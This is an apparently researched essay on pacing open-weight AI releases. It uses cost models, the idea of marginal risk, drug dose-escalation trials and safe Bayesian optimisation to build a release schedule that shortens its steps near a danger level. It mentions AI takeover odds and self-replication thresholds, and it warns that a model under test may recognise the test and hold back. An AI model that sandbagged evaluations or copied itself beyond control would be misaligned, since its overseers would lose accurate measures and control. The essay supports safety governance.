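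In hacking, AISI found that open models tested this year lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

At the illustrative rate of 9x a year, a four-month lag corresponds to a factor of about 2.1 and a seven-month lag to 3.6, which leaves little room for slow stages. A developer that takes 2x steps and observes each model for six months advances only 4x a year. If a rival's open models start level and improve 9x a year, they will match the developer's next release in less than four months, more than two months before the developer publishes it.

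When a rival publishes a stronger model, capable attackers will move to it, so further months without incident from the developer's weaker model are less informative. But the developer can test the rival's model, collect modified versions of it and look for misuse, much as Thinking Machines did when it compared Inkling with other companies' models. The developer may be able to skip a stage if the rival's model is as strong as the one planned for that stage. The capability level at which a model becomes dangerous stays the same, however, so a rival's release is not a reason to take a larger step towards it.

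AISI points out that the lag also gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. If a developer takes smaller steps but its rivals don't, defenders gain only as much time as the fastest rival allows.

### Weighing the costs against an overshoot

Small steps are worth their cost if they prevent enough harm. A simple cost function puts the terms together:

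*total cost = stages × cost per stage + doubling-months × monthly value of a doubling + chance of overshoot × harm from an overshoot*

An overshoot means publishing a model that is past the danger level. A developer can estimate the harm from one using the method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026). The method multiplies the number of attacks per year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. It then multiplies the result by a factor for how the company releases the model. This factor is 1 for access through a public API, below 1 for restricted access, and can be above 1 for open weights.

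All the inputs in this example are invented. Each stage costs $10 million, and delaying one doubling by one month costs $2 million. The chance of an overshoot is 0.5% for a 2x step and rises with the square of the number of doublings, so it is 2% for a 4x step and 4.5% for an 8x step. Over the whole 64x series, the chance of at least one overshoot is about 3% with 2x steps, 6% with 4x steps and 9% with 8x steps.

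| Step | Stages and delay | Total if an overshoot does $100 million of harm | $2 billion | $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | $186 million | $189 million | $246 million | $336 million |
| 4x | $102 million | $108 million | $222 million | $402 million |
| 8x | $74 million | $83 million | $254 million | $524 million |

The best choice moves from 8x to 4x when the harm passes about $0.9 billion, and from 4x to 2x at $2.8 billion.

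The result depends heavily on the assumption that a step with twice as many doublings is more than twice as risky. Forecasts get worse with distance, which is some reason to believe this. But if risk were proportional to the number of doublings, every series would carry the same total risk, and the one with the fewest stages would always be cheapest. The assumption also requires each stage to produce evidence in time for the next. If the evidence arrives one stage late, a developer taking 2x steps pays $186 million and, at best, faces about the same 6% risk as in the 4x series.

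Testing and delay burden the developer and its users, while too large a step mostly harms other people. A company that considers only the effects on itself will therefore choose larger steps than the table supports.

Real estimates of the harm are very uncertain, but some are far above $5 billion. Under Anterola and colleagues' central assumptions, a company would have to reduce access to about 1.5% of the exposure of a public API to keep the extra harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year, which implies roughly $67 billion a year for a model on a public API. They based their capability assumptions on Claude Mythos Preview and describe their inputs as their own illustrative guesses. With harm on that scale, even the 3% risk in the 2x series has an expected cost of $2 billion, about eleven times the cost of all the testing and delay. The developer would then need to ask whether to continue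 the series at all, because a better step size would not lower the risk enough.

### Small rises that compound

Risk, like capability, can build up over small steps if the developer compares each release only with the last one. Suppose every model raises the risk by 20% over its predecessor, and reviewers accept 20% as small. After ten releases, the risk is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times its starting level, although reviewers never approved more than a 20% increase at once. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario, and Tse and colleagues give the same warning about successive open-weight releases.

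Percentages also hide how much the steps grow in absolute terms. If each model in the series raises expected deaths by 20%, starting from a baseline of 10 a year, the first adds 2 deaths a year and the tenth adds about 10. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating marginal risk in absolute terms for this reason, noting that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

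Company policies leave room for this kind of drift. Microsoft's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), considers how much a model adds to what is already available, "including currently available open-weights models". GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that some companies may weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers do not consistently say whether their baseline includes existing AI models.

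The reply is that marginal risk measures how much a release decision changes the risk. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects almost nobody. Tse and colleagues accept this for a model that "merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere".

*marginal risk is bs* rejects marginal-risk reasoning entirely, and asks whether anyone would accept it from a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison is only partly fair. A second careless laboratory adds its full 1% whatever the first one does, whereas a second identical model mostly gives the same attackers another copy of what they already had. But models are rarely identical, and a new one that is cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune can add risk even if it scores the same on every test.

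The reply also holds only for models that are already public. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count the models they expect competitors to release, each may act recklessly because it assumes the others will.

The remedy is to keep a fixed reference alongside the moving one. The *International AI Safety Report* says companies or regulators must first set a stable level of tolerable risk, and then compare marginal risk with it. In the example, if the limit is three times the original risk, the sixth release stays just within it, at 2.99 times, and the seventh exceeds it, at 3.6 times, although the seventh is no larger a step than the others. The reference can also be a date, as in one of Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons, which depends on what a team could do with a model that it could not do in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. For each release,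 a developer can then report both the change from what is public now, which measures the effect of that release, and the change from the fixed date, which measures the total effect of the series so far.

If other companies' models have already pushed the total past the limit, withholding an equivalent model won't bring it back down. Comparison with the fixed reference still shows that the situation has become unacceptable and that society needs better defences, while comparison with last month's models would not.

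### Whether staging is worth it at all

When a new model is far from the danger level and does only slightly more than one that people can already download, staging its release delays the benefits and prevents almost no harm. Tse and colleagues recommend only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below the closed frontier, and in the invented example the largest steps are the best choice when an overshoot does little damage. But this reasoning applies only if advances are small and the danger is distant, and in hacking neither is a safe assumption any more. AISI counts two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, among the largest jumps in ability it has seen, and open models have been following closed ones by a few months.

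AI Frontiers objects to precaution as unfair, because a company that controls access to its model can meet a demanding safety rule that an open developer can't. It argues that if uncertainty alone is enough to hold a model back, open models will always trail closed ones, and everyone who needs a capable model will have to rent it from a few large companies. The article proposes allowing open release by default and restricting it only on confident evidence of serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

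The unequal burden is real, and a staged series adds to it. But the AI Frontiers article also argued in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages", which is no longer true of hacking. Asking for confident evidence of harm also favours release when the harm would be rare and hard to trace, because an observation period can't supply that evidence in time. The article does accept that governments could, if necessary, require a documented decision and outside evaluations before release. A developer that moves quickly through its stages could meet those requirements without falling far behind.

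At the other extreme, a mistake near the danger level could do enormous harm. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* considers open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. It estimates that releasing them would kill around 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if only closed models with good safeguards had this ability. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post says killed about 30 million people. A chance of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths, so the estimate relies on a chance nearer 0.3% or on some deadlier pandemics, and the post stresses how uncertain it is. Valuing each life at $1 million to $10 million puts the loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. For economic benefits alone to offset that loss, open release would have to raise world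 output by about 0.1% to 1% over what the same model would achieve if it stayed closed.

Yet the post does not recommend campaigning against such releases. Its author thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems take control from humans. He or she also thinks open models reduce this risk, because outside researchers can study them and the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. Someone who thinks a takeover much less likely, or expects companies to give safety researchers good access to closed models, should reach the opposite conclusion from the same death toll. The author would also probably oppose open release once models could speed up AI research by around 1.5 times or copy themselves and survive without human help. This danger level is higher than the point at which models begin to help amateurs make weapons, but a developer that adopted it would still have to work out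 how large a step it could safely take towards it.

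## Writing a release schedule that shortens its steps near the danger level

Consider a developer that starts with a model 30x below the danger level and takes fixed 4x steps. Its first release is 4x as capable as the starting model, and its second is 16x as capable. If outsiders then improve the second model by 2x, it reaches 32x, past the danger level. A developer that shortens its steps as the remaining distance shrinks can move quickly at first and still stop in time. But it should write the rule for shortening them before it has a finished model it wants to publish.

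Two other fields have formal rules for moving cautiously towards a limit that nobody knows exactly. Doctors use them when raising the dose in the first human trials of a drug, and engineers use them when tuning machines and medical devices that can cause harm at the wrong settings.

### Raising the dose in a first human trial

Doctors run early trials of a cancer drug to find the maximum tolerated dose, at which a set share of patients, often a third, have severe side effects. They start with a low dose and traditionally raise it by the modified Fibonacci sequence, which *Principles of dose finding studies in cancer* gives as increases of 100%, 67%, 50%, 40% and then 33% at every later level. A starting dose of 1 rises to 2, 3.3, 5, 7 and 9.3.

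The increases get smaller because later doses are probably closer to the limit, but their sizes don't depend on where the limit is. Suppose a developer is 30x below the danger level and allows 2x for forecast error and 3x for post-release gain. By the step formula, it can go no more than 5x beyond its current model. The sequence reaches 5x in three steps, and the next increase, of 40%, would exceed that maximum.

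The term "modified Fibonacci" doesn't specify how large the increases are. Penel and Kramar (2012), in *What does a modified-Fibonacci dose-escalation actually correspond to?*, give a version without the 40% step. They reviewed 81 trials reported as using the sequence and found that the typical second increase was 50%, not 67%. In 13 of the trials, at least one increase was well above the planned one. They recommend dropping the term and listing every dose. A developer that promises only "decreasing steps" leaves itself the same freedom over step size, so its schedule needs numbers or a formula.

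Escalation with overdose control, which Babb, Rogatko and Zacks (1998) introduced in *Cancer phase I clinical trials*, limits the estimated probability of overdosing a patient. The trial's designers choose a cap, such as 25%, and start with a probability distribution for the tolerable dose. They update the distribution after each patient, then give the next patient the dose that has an estimated 25% chance of exceeding the tolerable dose. Choosing 25% means treating an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size.

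Wheeler (2016), in *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control*, simulated a trial of this kind with a true limit of 300 milligrams per square metre of body surface. The trial initially assumed that the limit was equally likely to be anywhere from 140 to 425. The first patient received 140, and the second received 211, a quarter of the way up the range. The next doses were 243, 261 and 276, so the increases shrank from 51% to 15%, 7% and 6%. The dose still passed the true limit, reaching 336 for the eleventh patient, who had a severe reaction. Of the 40 patients, 9 (22.5%) received more than 300, close to the 25% that the cap allows.

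A developer can apply the same rule by taking the largest step that keeps the estimated chance of crossing the danger level under a cap. If the forecast error and the post-release gain are independent, a developer 30x below the danger level could take the 8x step calculated earlier under a 5% cap, or a step of nearly 18x under a 25% cap.

A 25% cap is tolerable in a cancer trial because a dose slightly above the limit only slightly raises a patient's chance of a severe reaction, but it is far too high for publishing weights. The risk also accumulates over a series of releases. If each of five models has a 5% chance of crossing the danger level, and the errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one crosses it.

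Some trials raise the cap towards 50% as evidence comes in. Wheeler showed that this can increase the dose immediately after a patient has had a severe reaction. Later in a trial, raising the cap by 4 or 5 percentage points, as real trials have done, can be enough to cause this. The paper recommends raising the cap only when there has been no severe reaction. It also recommends planning the increases before the trial, because investigators could otherwise decide on a dose first and then pick a cap that allows it. A developer that wants to publish a particular model will be similarly tempted to reduce its allowances.

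Regulators have sometimes preferred simpler limits. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rejected a trial plan that used overdose control. It required a design with fixed percentage increases instead. No increase could more than double the dose, and after the first moderate reaction no increase could exceed 50%. If a third or more of the patients at one dose had severe reactions, the dose could not rise, "even if the model recommends it".

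Rogatko, Cook-Wiens and colleagues (2015) objected in *Escalation with Overdose Control is More Efficient and Safer than Accelerated Titration*. In their simulations, overdose control gave more patients a dose near the true limit than any of six fixed-increase designs. When the starting dose was already at the limit, three of the fixed designs caused severe reactions in nearly half the simulated patients. Rogatko helped invent overdose control, so the comparison is not independent, but it makes sense that fixed steps do badly when they start close to the limit.

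Hard limits like the FDA's are still useful in case the statistical model is wrong. A developer can take the step its formula gives, up to a maximum of, say, 4x. With the same allowances, the formula alone would permit a step of almost 17x from 100x below the danger level.

### Limiting the distance from tested points

Safe Bayesian optimisation searches for good settings without trying harmful ones. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) tested their algorithm, SafeOpt, on data from electrical stimulation of rats with spinal injuries. Bad electrode settings are often painful and set back recovery, so SafeOpt tries only settings it can show to be safe.

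It needs at least one safe setting to start from, and an assumed limit, *L*, on how fast the safety score can change between nearby settings. It can then move this far from a setting it has tested:

*permitted distance = (lowest plausible score at the tested setting − lowest acceptable score) ÷ L*

Suppose the tested setting scores at least 7, the lowest acceptable score is 4, and the score can't fall by more than 1.5 per unit of distance. SafeOpt can then move up to 2 units. If the new setting scores at least 5, the next move can be at most 0.67 units. The steps shrink as the score approaches the minimum, but more measurements at the same setting can allow longer steps again by narrowing the range of plausible scores.

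SafeOpt may never reach the best setting, because it does not cross an unsafe region to get there. A developer that follows a similar rule has to accept that its staged releases may stop before they reach the model it hoped to publish.

For model releases, *L* is the steepest rise in harm per unit of capability. Nobody knows its value, so a developer has to assume one whenever it reasons from one stage to the next. In the earlier example of a 20-action task, one 4x step raised the completion rate by about 1 percentage point and the next raised it by more than 20. A developer that estimated *L* from the first step would have set it about 20 times too low.

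Engineers can sometimes get *L* from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025). They can't safely estimate it by experiment, because every trial used for the estimate would already have to be safe, as *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out. A developer of open weights faces two problems that the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) lists as open: estimating *L* and estimating the safety threshold.

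Even with a valid *L*, the method can fail if the range of plausible scores is too narrow. Fiedler and colleagues found that every implementation they knew of set this range by a rule of thumb, which invalidates the mathematical guarantee. They ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a test function with a valid *L* and one of these rules, a range of two standard deviations either side of the estimate. It broke the safety limit in 2,862 runs. A developer's allowances for forecast error and post-release gain are also rules of thumb, so it should not treat a step limit calculated from them as a guarantee.

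### Where the comparison with model releases fails

Doctors and engineers can reduce the level they are testing. In Wheeler's simulated trial, the dose fell from 336 to 320 after the severe reaction. A developer can make its next model weaker, but the stronger one stays in circulation. Dose-finding trials often locate the limit by going slightly past it, which a developer of open weights can't safely do.

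Drug trials and SafeOpt also collect many observations. Doctors commonly treat at least three patients at each dose, and SafeOpt can test a setting repeatedly before moving on. A developer usually releases a model at each capability level only once, and gets a single, incomplete record of how people used it. A whole series of releases may contain only three or four levels.

Harm from published weights can also take much longer to appear than a drug reaction. The trial plan that the FDA rejected counted severe reactions within a four-week treatment cycle, while evidence of misuse may take six months or more to reach a developer, if it ever does.

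A developer therefore can't use the percentages from drug trials to decide how large its own steps should be. It can still base each step on the remaining distance to the danger level, cap the step in case its estimate of that distance is wrong, and decide in advance what evidence would justify a longer step.

### Three decisions on one schedule

The following schedule uses invented numbers. Model A is public and 30x below the danger level. The developer allows 2x for forecast error and 3x for post-release gain, which limits the next step to 5x. It plans model B as a 4x step to leave some room. B comes out as forecast, so it is 7.5x below the danger level.

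If the allowances stay the same, the limit for model C is 7.5 ÷ (2 × 3), or 1.25x. The two steps multiply to 5x, the limit the developer started with. Adding more stages doesn't raise that limit unless the evidence from a stage justifies smaller allowances.

Suppose evidence from B reduces the allowances to 1.3x for forecast error and 2x for post-release gain. The limit for C rises to 7.5 ÷ (1.3 × 2), or about 2.9x. The developer plans C as a 2.5x step, and C also matches its forecast, which leaves 3x before the danger level.

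For model D, the same allowances give a limit of 1.15x. That gain is too small to justify another round of testing and waiting, so the developer stops publishing weights and offers D only on its own servers.

| Decision | Distance left | Allowances | Step limit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 30x | 2x and 3x | 5x | 4x |
| B to C | 7.5x | 1.3x and 2x | 2.9x | 2.5x |
| C to D | 3x | 1.3x and 2x | 1.15x | Keep D's weights private |

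If the developer had already trained D and measured it accurately, the limit would be 1.5x.

The second decision depends on whether the evidence from B supports the smaller allowances, and one good forecast is not enough to show that it does. A forecast will land within 10% of the result about 18% of the time by luck if the right forecast allowance is 2x, and about 45% of the time if it is 1.3x. A single close forecast therefore favours the smaller allowance by only about 2.5 to 1. Three independent close forecasts would favour it by about 16 to 1, so the developer should also make forecasts for small models that it trains for the purpose and include them in its backtest.

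The developer could reduce the post-release allowance from 3x to 2x only if it had tracked how far outsiders improved B and had tested C with everything they learned. Before publishing B, it should also decide what results would justify each reduction. If it waits until it knows how strong it wants C to be, it can pick the allowances that permit C.

### If stage B shows that the danger level was wrong

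Suppose that during stage B, researchers find that companies fix security flaws much more slowly than the developer assumed. Attackers therefore need only half as much capability to do serious damage, so the danger level is 15x above A instead of 30x, and only 3.75x above B.

Even with the reduced allowances, the limit for C falls from 2.9x to 1.4x. But an estimate that was wrong by a factor of 2 could be wrong again. If the developer adds a 1.5x allowance for further error, the limit becomes 3.75 ÷ (1.3 × 2 × 1.5), or 0.96x. Since this is below 1x, the developer should not publish anything stronger than B until it has a better estimate of the danger level.

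With a larger error, B itself may be dangerous. If the danger level is only 10x above A, a 3x gain after release would take B from 4x to 12x. The developer can't withdraw B, but it can warn defenders, look for dangerous modified versions and give security teams early access to stronger hosted models. If B had been only a 2x step, the same gain would have taken it to 6x, below the danger level.

An adaptive schedule has a weakness because the developer takes its largest steps at the start, when it knows least about where the danger level is. A fixed cap on every step provides some protection. The developer can also put more early effort into checking the danger level than into refining its capability forecasts.

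In a drug trial in Rennes, France, the dose kept rising even though the drug was more potent than predicted. In January 2016, healthy volunteers were taking BIA 10-2474, which blocks an enzyme in the brain. France's medicines agency, ANSM, set up an expert committee to investigate the trial. According to the *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), animal data implied that the drug would block the enzyme completely at 10 to 40 milligrams. In the volunteers, 5 milligrams blocked it almost completely and 0.25 milligrams blocked about half. The effect also went from nothing to nearly complete over an unusually narrow range of concentrations.

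The trial nevertheless went on to 20 milligrams a day and then 50, and one volunteer died. Scrip's *French Trial Tragedy* reports that the first serious reaction came on the fifth day at 50 milligrams, and that dosing continued after the volunteer went to hospital.

The committee also criticised the timing, according to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin. The groups followed each other so closely, and analysis took so long, that investigators had almost no chance to adjust the next dose if the drug's behaviour stopped being proportional to the dose. For the planned 100-milligram dose, they would have had to rely on data from the 20-milligram group. A developer is in the same position if it has to choose the next release before it has evidence from the latest one.

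Blocking the enzyme completely does not necessarily poison someone, and the committee considered that the drug might have done its damage by acting on other enzymes. The missed prediction therefore did not reveal the toxic dose, but it showed that the animal data were a poor guide to the drug's effects in people. That was a good reason to stop and check before raising the dose.

### What the schedule should contain

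The European Medicines Agency revised its rules for first human trials after the accident in Rennes, with effect from February 2018, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. Under the agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks*, a trial plan should state the largest permitted dose increase between groups and the maximum number of groups. The size of each increase should reflect how steeply the effect rises with dose, how uncertain that relationship is, and whether doctors could detect harm before it becomes serious or irreversible.

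A developer can write its release schedule in much the same way. These are possible entries for the invented example, written before it publishes B:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scale | Effective compute, measured on a fixed version of the hacking tests |
| Danger level | 30x above A, where a model should complete a specified attack in 10% of attempts |
| Step limit | Remaining distance divided by the allowances, and never more than 4x |
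| Predictions | A 95% range for B's score on each test, and for how much outsiders will improve B in a year |
| Minimum observation period | Six months after publishing B's weights |

The predictions have to be specific enough to be proved wrong, such as "B will score between 35 and 47 on the biology test" rather than "B will perform in line with expectations." The developer should publish them or give a dated copy to an outside reviewer, so that it can't change them later. It should also predict what people will do with B, such as which kinds of misuse will appear and how soon someone will publish a version with the refusals removed.

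The schedule then needs conditions for each possible decision:

| Decision | Condition |
|---|---|
| Proceed | The predictions held, the observation period is over, and the finished model is within the step limit |
| Shorten the step | The distance fell or an allowance rose, but the new limit is still at least 1.2x |
| Hold | A prediction failed, a test stopped being informative, or there is a credible report of serious misuse, and the developer has not yet explained it |
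| Switch to restricted access | The limit is below 1.2x, or tests can't rule out that the model has reached the danger level |

If more than one condition applies, the developer should follow the most cautious one. The 1.2x cutoff is a judgement about when a release no longer justifies a stage, and another developer could reasonably choose a different figure.

The European Medicines Agency lets trial investigators extend the review between doses if the trial plan allows it, but always requires a formal amendment to shorten the review. Similarly, a developer should be free to lengthen an observation period at any time, but it should have to publish a reason and get outside approval before shortening one.

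Each stopping rule in a drug trial must also specify whether the stop is temporary or final. After a temporary stop, investigators can restart without amending the protocol only if they meet conditions set in advance. In a release schedule, a hold after a missed prediction might end once the developer has found the cause and correctly forecast the results of three new small models. Without a condition like this, the developer can end a hold because people are tired of waiting.

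Two other provisions of the guideline are also useful for weight releases. Investigators compare the maximum exposure with the highest drug level in any one person, not the group's average. A developer should likewise judge B by the strongest modified version anyone has made. The guideline also requires any group reviewing a trial's safety to put its conclusions in writing before the trial moves on, and suggests including independent experts. Outside review is even more useful before a release of weights, because reviewers can't stop the release once it has happened.

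Restricted access can be temporary. Thinking Machines notes that a model held back today may become less risky as defences improve. In the example, if better defences doubled the danger level to 60x above A after C was public, the remaining distance would grow from 3x to 6x, and the limit for D would rise from 1.15x to 2.3x. The developer would need evidence that organisations had put those defences in place, and Thinking Machines says it has not yet settled how to measure this.

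### Recognising a failing schedule

A missed prediction can matter even when the model is still safe to publish. Suppose the developer forecast B at 4x above A, but tests before release put it at 6x. With a 3x post-release allowance, a finished model may be up to 10x above A, so the developer can still publish B. But B is only 5x below the danger level, and the original allowances (2x for forecast error and 3x for post-release gains) require 6x, so the developer can't plan a stronger C. It also can't reduce the forecast allowance to 1.3x, because this forecast missed by 1.5x. The developer should find the cause of the miss and refit its curve before it plans another model.

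If B scores below its predicted range, the developer should test it again with more effort. The testers may have missed some of B's ability, or B may have recognised the test and held back. Until the retest is done, the developer should use the forecast, not the lower score, to calculate the remaining distance.

Saturated tests are harder to notice because they can make a schedule look successful. If every model scores near zero, the forecasts will keep coming true until a model suddenly succeeds. If every model scores near 100%, a large step will look like a small one. In both cases, the developer no longer knows how far its models are from the danger level and should hold the next release.

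When a test becomes too easy, the developer needs a harder one on which the current model sometimes succeeds. It should run the earlier models on the new test too, so that it can measure past and future steps on the same scale. The schedule can help avoid a long delay by requiring the developer to have the harder test ready when a model reaches a set score on the old one, such as 80%.

A changed training recipe is the earliest warning, because the developer knows about it before there is a model to test. New data or a new training method makes the accuracy of past forecasts less relevant, since forecast errors were larger on unfamiliar model families.

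If the developer changes its recipe between B and C, it should go back to the original 2x forecast allowance. The limit for C then falls from 2.9x to 7.5 ÷ (2 × 2), or 1.9x, so the planned 2.5x step is too large. The developer can make C smaller or train several small models with the new recipe to see whether its forecasts still hold. If the recipe adds a lot of data in a dangerous domain, even a 2x allowance may be too small, and the developer should rely on tests of the finished model.

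Competition can lead a developer to abandon a schedule that is otherwise working. Suppose a rival publishes a strong model, and the developer skips B and goes straight from A to C, a 10x step. The smaller allowances depended on evidence from B, so the developer has to use the original ones. C could then reach 10 × 2 × 3, or 60x, which is twice the danger level.

Outsiders may not be able to tell that a developer has skipped a stage. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta released its most advanced models at the time with open weights but published no assessment of them against its own safety framework. They add that outsiders can't verify whether a company follows its framework even when it has one. A published schedule would at least let outsiders see that a release was early or too large a step.

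The developer can respond to a rival without skipping safety checks. It can test sooner, offer C on its own servers, or use the rival's public model as evidence if that model is about as strong as B. If the developer still wants to exceed its limit, it should first publish the new step, the revised allowances and the reasons for the change. Someone who doesn't gain from the release should have the power to block it while the weights are still private.
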